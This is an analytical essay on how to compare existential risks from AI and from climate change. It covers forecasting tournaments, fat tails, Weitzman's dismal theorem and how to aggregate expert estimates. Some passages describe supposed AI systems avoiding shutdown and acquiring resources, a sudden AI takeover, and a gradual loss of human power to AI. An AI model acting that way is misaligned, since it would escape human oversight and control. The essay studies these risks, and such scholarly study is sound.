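The participants looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument. The best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave this about a 1% chance of happening before 2030.

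### Selection, anchoring and false precision

The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, which would raise their estimates.

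The participants also had little expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in the field. He thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and he found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. But judging whether AI could defeat humanity also requires knowledge of war and politics, in which an AI researcher may have no advantage.

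People's estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% with one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another. The versions differed in whether they asked for percentages or odds and in the examples they gave. In the tournament, the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

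In a reply to readers of the institute's announcement, a staff member expected a smaller effect on the participants, because specialists already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably right, but the effect on the public was a factor of nearly a million, and an effect a thousand times weaker could still reverse most rankings. The institute could test this by giving specialists both versions.

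The figure of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe looks more exact than it is. It is the median of 88 superforecasters' estimates, and a different 88 would have produced different decimals. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knows how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. "A few per cent" would be as informative and mislead fewer people. But vague words are no safer than numbers, because one person may call a risk of 2% "high" while another uses the word only for 40%.

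In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more broadly that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on moral views most people do not share, uses arbitrary categories and neglects established methods of risk assessment. They want researchers to study how a catastrophe could happen separately from the ethics of extinction, bring more kinds of people into the field, and have its policy proposals decided democratically.

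The tournament supports part of this criticism. Its organizers chose categories that fit sudden dangers, and climate change received no estimate. More varied participants might also have questioned the five-year limit. But the criticism does not show whether existing estimates are too high or too low. Democratic debate about which harms matter and how much risk to accept cannot establish how likely an engineered pandemic is, so the field still needs better evidence and forecasters whose records people can check.

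### Checking the forecasts against events

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

Participants had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Specialists had given that result a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on the Olympiad and three standard tests of AI ability, and superforecasters 9.7%. These errors count as fewer than four separate mistakes, because one wrong belief about the pace of AI would cause all of them.

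Participants had also overestimated how quickly climate technology would progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists, 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

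Both errors suggest more danger than participants expected, because AI is advancing faster and two of the tools for limiting warming are arriving more slowly. The results therefore give no clear reason to rate AI as more or less dangerous relative to climate change. They also cover only technological progress, and errors about test scores or hydrogen prices may have little bearing on the chance of mass deaths.

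Overall, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Such simple rules do well when most questions concern slow trends or rare events that do not occur, but they would miss the rare catastrophe that the exercise was meant to anticipate.

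The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about 2100. These results therefore don't justify dismissing either the specialists' 12% or the superforecasters' 2.13%. The reciprocal scores do point to the lower figures, since the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small social group who already knew one another's opinions. The next large set of questions closes in 2030.

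The institute has since set up a panel to follow expert opinion on AI over several years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's results from April and May. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI by 2060 and specialists by 2046, using a different definition. The two groups now seem to agree more about dates, though the institute suspects that the experts are still underestimating progress. These forecasts help with the first step of a chain like Carlsmith's, but they do not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

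### What each source can estimate

| Source | For fast transitions | For slow systemic risks | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's long survival | Shows how low the natural background is | Limits natural changes in climate, not human-caused warming | Applying the limit to new dangers |
| Records of wars, pandemics and fallen states | Rough rates for natural pandemics, weak limits for nuclear war, almost nothing for AI | How often states end and what may weaken them | Treating the end of a state as the end of civilization |
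| Physical models | How far a given weapon or pathogen might spread harm | Warming for a given path of emissions, with a stated range | Quoting the chance of warming as the chance of catastrophe |
| Chains of conditional probabilities | Which step matters most on one route | The same, from failing ecosystems to famine and collapse | Ignoring links between steps, or leaving out other routes |
| One author's estimates | A rough order of magnitude | A rough order of magnitude from the same judge | Reading a rounded guess as a measurement |
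| The 2022 tournament | Probabilities for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, with wide disagreement | Warming and climate technology, but not deaths from climate change | Selection, anchoring and too many decimal places |
| Reviews of past forecasts | Whether people misjudged the pace of AI | Whether people misjudged the pace of climate technology | Assuming that short-run accuracy carries over to 2100 |

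## Handling extreme outcomes and deep uncertainty

Two risks can have the same chance of causing a serious loss but very different chances of causing an enormous one. Suppose each has a 1% chance of exceeding some loss L. The first has a thin tail, and its losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The second has a fat tail, and its losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so each doubling of the loss divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

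| Loss | Chance of exceeding it, thin tail | Chance of exceeding it, fat tail |
|---|---:|---:|
| L | 1% | 1% |
| 2L | under 2 in a million | 0.35% |
| 5L | practically zero | 0.09% |
| 10L | practically zero | 0.03% |

If L is 800 million deaths, 10L is everyone alive. The fat-tailed risk then has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing everyone, while the thin-tailed one has practically none. An analyst who compared only the chances of reaching 800 million deaths would rate the two risks as equal.

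Past data may not be enough to show which kind of tail a risk has. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that under a normal distribution, a result more than three standard deviations above the average occurs only 0.13% of the time. A few hundred observations would probably include no such result, so they would be little help in estimating how quickly the probability falls beyond that point.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman fitted a power law and a normal distribution to the same two assumptions about warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C was 1.4% with the power law and less than one in a million with the normal distribution. Scientists have since narrowed the likely range of warming, so the example is more useful for showing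 how the choice of distribution affects the estimated chance of extreme outcomes than for estimating climate risk itself.

A thin-tailed probability curve can imply more danger than a fat-tailed one. At a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million, Weitzman's fat-tailed curve gave a 25% chance of at least 5°C of warming, and his thin-tailed curve gave 29%. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gave 3.2% and the thin-tailed curve gave 0.1%. The thin-tailed curve is therefore more worrying if 5°C would already be ruinous, and the fat-tailed curve is more worrying if only 10°C would be.

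The result also depends on how quickly harm grows with temperature. Weitzman criticized a standard formula in which 10°C of warming costs only 19% of world output. Under that formula, if the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would end up 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. He contrasted this with research finding that, with 11°C to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places that, at least once a year, became hot enough to kill a person in about six hours.

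### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's best-known argument is about not knowing how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of a loss above 6 is about one in a billion. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its average is still 1, but the chance of a loss above 6 rises to about 16 in a million, almost entirely because the standard deviation might be 1.5.

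Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) allows the spread of a normal distribution to be any size and assumes that people estimate it from a limited number of observations. The normal distribution then becomes a Student's t-distribution, whose tail follows a power law. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin, because extreme events are too rare for people to learn how often they occur.

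Money matters more to people who have less of it. In a common economic model, the value of one more unit of consumption is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra unit becomes a hundred times as valuable.

Weitzman combines the two steps by averaging that value over all possible futures. If y is the logarithm of consumption and f(y) is its probability density, the average, leaving out discounting, is:

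V = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, while f(y), which has a power-law tail, shrinks much more slowly. The worst futures therefore add more and more to the total, and V is infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, implies if taken literally that people should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

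Since nobody could pay an infinite amount, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization is considered to have ended. The minimum depends on λ, which measures how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of that outcome. When λ is 100, they would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, roughly what individuals would give up to remove the same risk of their own death. He thought λ should be much higher for civilization.

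With η at 2 and a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, he calculated that people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it if λ is 1,000. By the same formula, they should be willing to give up 33% if λ is 100. The minimum makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends heavily on λ, and nobody knows its value.

### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

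One condition is that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic. If it were true, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all consumption, even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

Another condition is that the uncertain quantity has no upper limit. Nordhaus used an Antarctic ice core to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could hardly cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had anticipated this objection and thought that even if physics limited the temperature, nobody could put a meaningful limit on the harm.

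The tail must also be fat enough for the theorem to apply. In Nordhaus's simplified version, consumption follows a power law, so whether the theorem applies depends on how the exponent compares with η. Across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. Taking 3 as a typical exponent for these falls, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4.

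That figure appears to be one too high, because he applied a formula for probability densities to an exponent estimated from cumulative probabilities. A requirement of 3 would still exceed the value of 2 that Weitzman used. But for falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so the evidence against the theorem is weaker for the large losses that matter most. These countries also collapsed while others could still trade with them and send aid, which might not be possible in a global catastrophe.

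Nordhaus also found a mistake in Weitzman's 2009 estimate of a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming. Weitzman had based the estimate partly on an average of the 95th percentiles from 22 studies, which is correct only if all the studies use the same data. If one survey questions 10 people and another 10,000, the two together are about as precise as the large survey, but averaging their margins of error gives roughly half the margin of the small one.

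Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their dispute suggests. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that infinity was a "side show" and that the real problem was how much the results depend on obscure assumptions about extremes. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus agreed that extreme events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when to rely on cost–benefit analysis. So unlikely extreme outcomes can matter a great deal even when the expected loss is finite. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), John Quiggin attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

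Nordhaus's draft includes a practical test, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. An analyst first plans for earthquakes that occur at least once a century, then includes those that occur once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the safe building distance stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes hardly matter. If it rises but levels off, they matter, but the analysis still gives a stable answer. If it keeps rising, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, the analysis has no stable answer. An analyst can test a comparison of AI and climate change the same way, by including ever less likely outcomes and checking whether the ranking settles.

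The test should concern what people can change. Nordhaus points out that an asteroid too large for any defence to stop may dominate the expected loss but have no effect on the best policy.

### Uncertain parameters and rival models

In Weitzman's theory, the tail becomes thinner as people accumulate observations and prior knowledge. He used this to argue that climate change was more worrying than several other dangers. For example, astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which gave him some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild species. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes but gave no specific reason to rank them below climate change. He admitted that his ranking might be little more than intuition. By his theory, AI should have a fat tail, because there are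 few past cases and no accepted model of its effects.

The physical uncertainty in climate change is largely about the values of parameters such as climate sensitivity. Scientists agree on the underlying physics, and better measurements can narrow the range of estimates. They know much less about the social consequences.

Analysts disagree about whether to model transformative AI as an intelligence explosion or as a normal technology. This is an example of deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

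There is a good argument that deep uncertainty justifies giving more weight to the larger AI estimates. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance to a model in which the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and an 80% chance to one in which it is 0.1%. The overall risk is about 4.1%. Cutting the 0.1% to 0.01% only lowers the total to 4.0%, so a model with a very low risk does little to reduce the overall estimate unless the analyst is also confident that it is correct. Weitzman argued similarly that a policymaker who finds a fat tail and a thin tail equally plausible should favour the fat one, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it.

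But there is also a case for giving the larger estimates less weight. When evidence is scarce, it is easy to invent alarming models as well as reassuring ones, and a large estimate can dominate an average even if it is no better supported. In a related criticism, Nordhaus objected that the dismal theorem treats people as if they learned only from samples, when scientists also use theory and other knowledge. If an analyst lowered the probability of the alarming model from 20% to 2%, for example because AI kept meeting the same practical obstacles, the total would fall from 4.1% to about 0.5%.

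Deep uncertainty is a strong reason not to put the risk from AI close to zero, but a weak reason to adopt the highest estimate. The probability that the alarming model is correct matters most, so analysts should state it and give evidence for it. They should do the same for the social effects of ecological collapse, where the models are also poor. Otherwise they would give AI extra weight for ignorance that affects both risks.

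### Averaging divided experts

Suppose half the experts put the risk from AI at 10% and half put it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.1 × 0.001, is 1%. If everyone put the risk from ecological breakdown at 2%, AI would rank first by the arithmetic mean and second by the geometric mean, even though the experts' estimates are the same in both cases.

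The arithmetic mean makes sense when one group is right and the analyst has no idea which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when everyone is estimating the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Each average has a weakness. The arithmetic mean hardly responds to how confident the sceptics are. If they lower their estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, it stays at about 5%. The geometric mean does respond, falling to about 0.03%, but a single estimate of zero would make it zero, however good everyone else's reasons were.

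When experts fall into two camps over which model is right, the arithmetic mean is usually the better choice. But giving the camps equal weight is itself a judgement. If only a quarter of the experts were in the worried camp, the mean would be 2.6%, so the result depends on how the organizers chose the experts. An analyst should report both averages and the two original estimates, because 5% may be a figure that no expert believes.

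### Precaution and tiny probabilities

Precautionary arguments hold that people should guard against a catastrophe even before they can estimate its probability well. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent applied this reasoning to a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, which some people had feared might create exotic matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used observations of stars to estimate that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called the experiment safe.

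Kent multiplied that limit by a population of six billion and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious limit gave 60,000. These were upper limits, not estimates, and the real risk could have been zero. Physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible. But Kent objected that the limits alone were not reassuring enough. He calculated that to match established policy on radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even if future generations were given no weight.

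He mainly proposed that people agree on an acceptable level of risk before an experiment and include experts with no stake in it. This would also help with AI, where companies often test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough. His numerical standard is less useful for AI or climate change, because every realistic policy would probably fail it, including doing nothing.

Precaution also supports opposing choices when both action and inaction could lead to disaster. Delaying AI might postpone defences against pandemics. Weitzman recognized that his own precautionary principle might "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and that remedies for warming, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, carry their own risks of extreme harm.

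It helps to ask which choices people could reverse. According to research that Weitzman cites, about 70% of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide would remain a century after emissions stopped, and about 40% after a thousand years, so the effects of delaying emissions cuts are hard to reverse. An AI company can end a pause at any time, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

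A more basic objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses can outweigh everything else. If a catastrophe would prevent a trillion trillion future lives, a one in a trillion chance of it outweighs the certain death of everyone now alive. Anyone could then win an argument by imagining a larger loss, a problem that Nordhaus's asteroid example illustrates.

If an analyst ignores every risk below some probability cutoff, the result depends on how they divide the risks. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, a thousand separate risks of 1 in a million each would be ignored, although together they amount to about 0.1%. Limiting how much any single outcome can count avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to justify the limit.

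The objection is much weaker against the risks that people usually compare. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths is serious even without counting an astronomical number of future people, and Quiggin points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, have a probability below 5%. Comparing the effects on future generations separately answers much of the objection.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

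Robust decision methods look for options that do reasonably well across many scenarios, so people can act without first agreeing on which scenario is most likely. Suppose a government can spend a fixed sum on controls for a fast technology, on protecting ecosystems, or on general resilience, such as food reserves and disease monitoring. The assumed losses are in millions of deaths:

| Option | If the fast danger is severe | If the slow danger is severe | Largest regret |
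|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology controls | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Ecosystem protection | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| General resilience | 200 | 180 | 100 |

Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in that scenario. General resilience is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is 100 million deaths, compared with 300 million or more for the others. It also has the lowest average loss if the chance that the fast danger is the severe one is between about 21% and 69%. People who disagree widely about AI could therefore support the same policy.

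The result depends on which options and scenarios the analyst includes. An absurd scenario with enormous losses could determine the largest regret, just as a very unlikely outcome can dominate an average. A robust option may also be too weak to stop either danger, and food reserves would be little use against a hostile AI. The method works best for finding the conditions in which a plan fails and deciding in advance what signs would call for changing it.

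### Comparing like with like

The commonest error in handling extremes is to set the worst case of one risk beside the central case of the other. Suppose an analyst has these estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe:

| Danger | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 1% | 10% |
| Ecological breakdown | 0.5% | 5% |

AI is twice as likely as ecological breakdown to cause a catastrophe on both the central and the high estimates. But comparing the high estimate for AI with the central one for ecological breakdown makes AI look twenty times as likely to cause one, and the opposite mismatch makes ecological breakdown look five times as likely as AI to do so.

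When figures come from different sources, readers can easily miss that they are comparing a worst case for one danger with a central estimate for another. The British officials' assessment of ecosystems describes a reasonable worst case, while the forecasting tournament's figures for AI are medians. A climate study that assumes very high emissions also describes a bad case, even if it reports only the average result. One warning sign is wording such as "could" or "up to" for one danger and "expected" for the other.

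Analysts can avoid mismatched comparisons by labelling every figure as a central estimate, a high estimate or the result of a particular scenario, and comparing only figures with the same label. If a source gives only a worst case for one danger, analysts should look for an equally unlikely case for the other or leave that comparison out.

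## Allowing for risks that mix and feed each other

At a RAND event in 2024, five of the organization's researchers named the AI risks that worried them most, and those risks differed in speed as well as subject. Jeff Alstott feared that AI could give someone the knowledge to bring back smallpox. Benjamin Boudreaux worried more about harms that worsen gradually than about a sudden event, and compared AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" (RAND, *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, 2024).

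If both men are right, AI is a fast risk and a slow one. Nuclear weapons are similar. Ord contrasted them with climate change in a passage that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). He wrote that nuclear weapons burst onto the scene through an unpredictable breakthrough, while climate change continued a centuries-long expansion of old technologies. But the nuclear arsenals then grew for decades, and Kasirzadeh uses that build-up as an example of danger that accumulates. "Fast" and "slow" therefore describe the stages of a particular route to catastrophe better than they describe a hazard:

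| Route | How the danger builds | How the worst harm arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Over decades, as arsenals and tensions grow | Within hours, then years of hunger |
| Ecological breakdown | Over decades | Suddenly in places, as harvests fail and states ban exports |
| Sudden AI takeover | Over years of development | Abruptly |
| Accumulated AI harms | Over years or decades | Abruptly, after a trigger |
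| Gradual loss of influence to AI | Over years or decades | At no particular moment |

### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

In the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

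In the decisive case, one system can reach almost everything that matters, and it becomes harder to stop as it gains resources. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage one group of institutions, such as banks or the press. The damage spreads through the connections between institutions, and each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next one.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have ruined public debate, and blocs led by the United States and China run separate financial systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Together, the earlier problems leave nobody able to contain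 the effects of the blackout, though none of them would have ended civilization alone.

An analyst who looks only at what triggered a collapse can misjudge its cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a continent-wide blackout, and one such shock in a thousand leads to collapse. The cumulative risk of collapse over fifty years is 0.5%. If society weakens so that the share of shocks leading to collapse doubles every decade, the cumulative risk rises to 3.1%, and more than half of it falls in the last ten years. After a collapse, an investigator might well blame the cyberattack that caused the blackout, a fast danger, although about five sixths of the risk came from the slow weakening.

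Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent worldwide decline. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but not that it would be permanent. It killed about 0.1% of the world's population, and the same connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines. Her scenario makes a global catastrophe plausible, but it doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. The argument that failing ecosystems could lead to permanent collapse is weakest at the same point.

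Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage, because it encourages people to monitor warning signs and critical thresholds. But she leaves choosing the thresholds to later work, and until someone sets them, almost any bad news about AI could seem to support the hypothesis. Analysts could make the hypothesis easier to test by choosing measures in advance, such as how long hospitals can keep working when their automated systems fail.

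### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose their influence over society through steady improvements in AI, without a takeover or a collapse and even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If machines do nearly all the work better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

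Suppose a general strike today would stop 80% of a country's output. If machines later did 95% of the work, the same strike would stop only 5%. People would have the same legal right to strike, but a government could ignore them with little loss of output.

Changes in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce each other. Companies that replace workers with AI may grow faster than rivals and lobby for laws that favour automation. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has a reason to pass such laws. News and entertainment made by AI could persuade people that handing it more decisions is sensible.

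*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that decisions to hand work to AI could each be reasonable, even as together they weaken people's ability to challenge decisions or change course. It also stresses that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. People can keep meaningful control without supervising every action, as long as they can still revise the arrangements that govern AI. The danger becomes existential only if they lose that ability permanently.

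In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the process is gradual compared with the standard story of a sudden takeover. If it took fifteen years, it would still be much faster than the collapse of the Amazon, which British officials expect to take 50 to 100 years.

An obvious objection is that people could live on dividends from owning the machines, or on state payments funded by taxing AI companies, and their money would still give companies a reason to serve them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, and doubts that gradual disempowerment as a whole is as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. It gives more weight to a version in which AI systems follow people's aims imperfectly, without seeking power.

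Defenders of the argument reply that property has value only while the state protects it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends may have nothing to fall back on. People would therefore be more vulnerable, but it doesn't follow that a government would take advantage of them. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, since their governments also depend less on taxing workers. Many of these states give citizens little political say, but Norway remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when it found oil.

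People could also use politics to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and co-authors worry that such powers could survive in name after they stopped having much effect. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, although he does not decide how to spend the money. But British monarchs resisted losing power, and their opponents executed Charles I and drove James II from the throne. If people resisted their own loss of power as fiercely, gradual disempowerment could turn into open conflict.

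*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The companies' pauses in 2026 support this, because they show that people can interrupt progress. But those pauses followed break-ins and other visible failures, and a slow loss of influence might not produce an incident alarming enough to make anyone stop. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat disempowerment as the default outcome, but weaker evidence that people would notice the danger in time.

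### Sudden harm from slow environmental change

Like overfishing, other slow environmental changes can do sudden harm. Fertilizer and other nutrients accumulate in lakes and seas, where they can feed a rapid growth of algae that poisons shellfish or uses up the oxygen fish need. Overuse of antibiotics, on farms and elsewhere, helps bacteria evolve resistance, which contributed to an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019. Resistance develops over years, but an outbreak that drugs cannot treat could spread much faster.

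Both examples come from the 2023 report by the International Science Council and the UN disaster-reduction office on hazards that could escalate. The report draws on a review of the literature on global catastrophic risk, 254 responses to a survey of specialists, and two expert consultations. It ranks each hazard by the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 respondents who judged war between states thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no. The final list of ten included harmful algae and resistance to antimicrobial drugs as well as pandemics and nuclear winter.

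This method measures agreement, not probability or severity. Even if all 26 people agree that a war could escalate, that doesn't show how likely it is to do so. The survey excluded hazards with fewer than five responses, so a hazard that all five respondents considered dangerous could rank above one that 90 out of 100 did. The survey is still useful for finding dangers that deserve more study.

According to the report, climate change can worsen extreme weather, disrupt food supplies and make pandemics more likely, while AI could worsen wars and help people design pathogens. The report does not measure how strong these connections are. It includes volcanic eruptions among the dangers that climate change increases, a much less obvious effect than heatwaves. An analyst should therefore investigate each connection rather than give them all equal weight.

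### Climate stress and the control of technology

Climate damage could make dangerous technology harder to govern. The International Science Council points out that such damage makes infrastructure more expensive to maintain and leaves less capacity to deal with unrelated risks. A government that keeps rebuilding flooded towns may have less money and attention for inspecting laboratories or testing AI systems.

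Shortages could also increase the risk of war. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and depend on rivers of the Indus basin, so a long drought could worsen an already dangerous dispute. But shortages do not automatically lead to war. The two countries' 1960 water treaty survived several conflicts, and when India suspended it in 2025, the immediate cause was a terrorist attack, not a drought. Climate stress is more likely to aggravate an existing conflict than to start one by itself, so its contribution is hard to measure.

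If relations between powerful states worsened, those states would find it harder to agree on inspections of AI companies or limits on biological research. The International Science Council identifies the loss of international cooperation as one of the main ways hazards escalate. A slow environmental danger that damaged these relations could therefore raise the risk from a fast technology, even with no direct physical connection between the two.

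### AI's effects on the environment

AI also affects the environment, most directly through its use of electricity. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for about 70% of capacity. Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and larger purchases of renewable energy.

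If data centres used an extra 150 gigawatts all year, from a mix of power stations that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would add about 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit annually. It would make climate targets harder to meet, but it would not by itself turn moderate warming into extreme warming. Mining for metals and data centres' water use can also cause serious local damage, which this figure leaves out.

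The indirect effects could be larger. Schön and colleagues describe rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to do more of something. If AI reduced the fuel a delivery van uses per kilometre by 20%, and companies responded by driving 30% further, total fuel use would rise by 4%. AI that made oil cheaper to find could also make more of it worth extracting. Schön and colleagues also warn of path dependence: once people have built farms, factories or power grids around a technology, switching to another becomes expensive.

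They could not quantify these effects precisely. They based their framework on a review of published work, for which one author selected the sources, and added six interviews to illustrate it. This evidence shows that electricity use is an incomplete measure of AI's environmental impact, but it isn't enough to calculate the full impact.

AI could also help with climate change by helping engineers balance wind and solar power, discovering materials for batteries, or giving people earlier warning of floods. If it reduced the world's emissions by 2%, the cut would more than offset the extra data-centre emissions in the example. But a better design for a power grid reduces emissions only if someone builds it. Solar panels, batteries and hardier crops are also products of technological progress, so slowing all technology could make climate change harder to manage. Limits on a specific danger,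 such as AI agents that can break into computer networks, would hinder work on climate change much less.

### Risk factors and double counting

Ord thought climate change mattered more as a risk factor, making other catastrophes more likely, than as a direct cause of one. Suppose climate change has a 0.1% chance of directly causing a global catastrophe this century and also raises the chance of a catastrophic war from 1% to 1.5%. Its indirect contribution would then be 0.5 percentage points, five times its direct one.

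A table of direct causes hides this, because it puts the whole 1.5% under war and only 0.1% under climate change. Adding the missing half point to climate change corrects that figure, but if the analyst leaves war at 1.5%, the total rises from 1.6% to 2.1% and counts the same wars twice. The analyst can avoid this by showing the shared part separately:

| | By direct cause | With the shared part separate | Reduction if the danger did not exist |
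|---|---:|---:|---:|
| War | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6 points |
| War made more likely by climate change | Included under war | 0.5% | Included in both rows |
| Total | 1.6% | 1.6% | Do not add |

These figures treat the catastrophes as separate events, which makes almost no difference when the probabilities are this small. The half point can appear in two rows of the last column because each row shows the reduction from preventing one risk, and preventing either climate change or war would eliminate the wars that climate change makes more likely. Adding the two reductions together would double-count the half point.

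The result depends heavily on the strength of the connection. If climate change raised the chance of war only from 1% to 1.05%, its indirect contribution would be half its direct one instead of five times as large. Analysts could estimate the strength of the connection by asking the same forecasters how likely a catastrophic war would be with 2°C of warming and with 3°C. The analysts would need to specify that everything else stays the same, because forecasters might otherwise assume that a warmer world also has worse governments, and attribute the effects of bad government to the climate.

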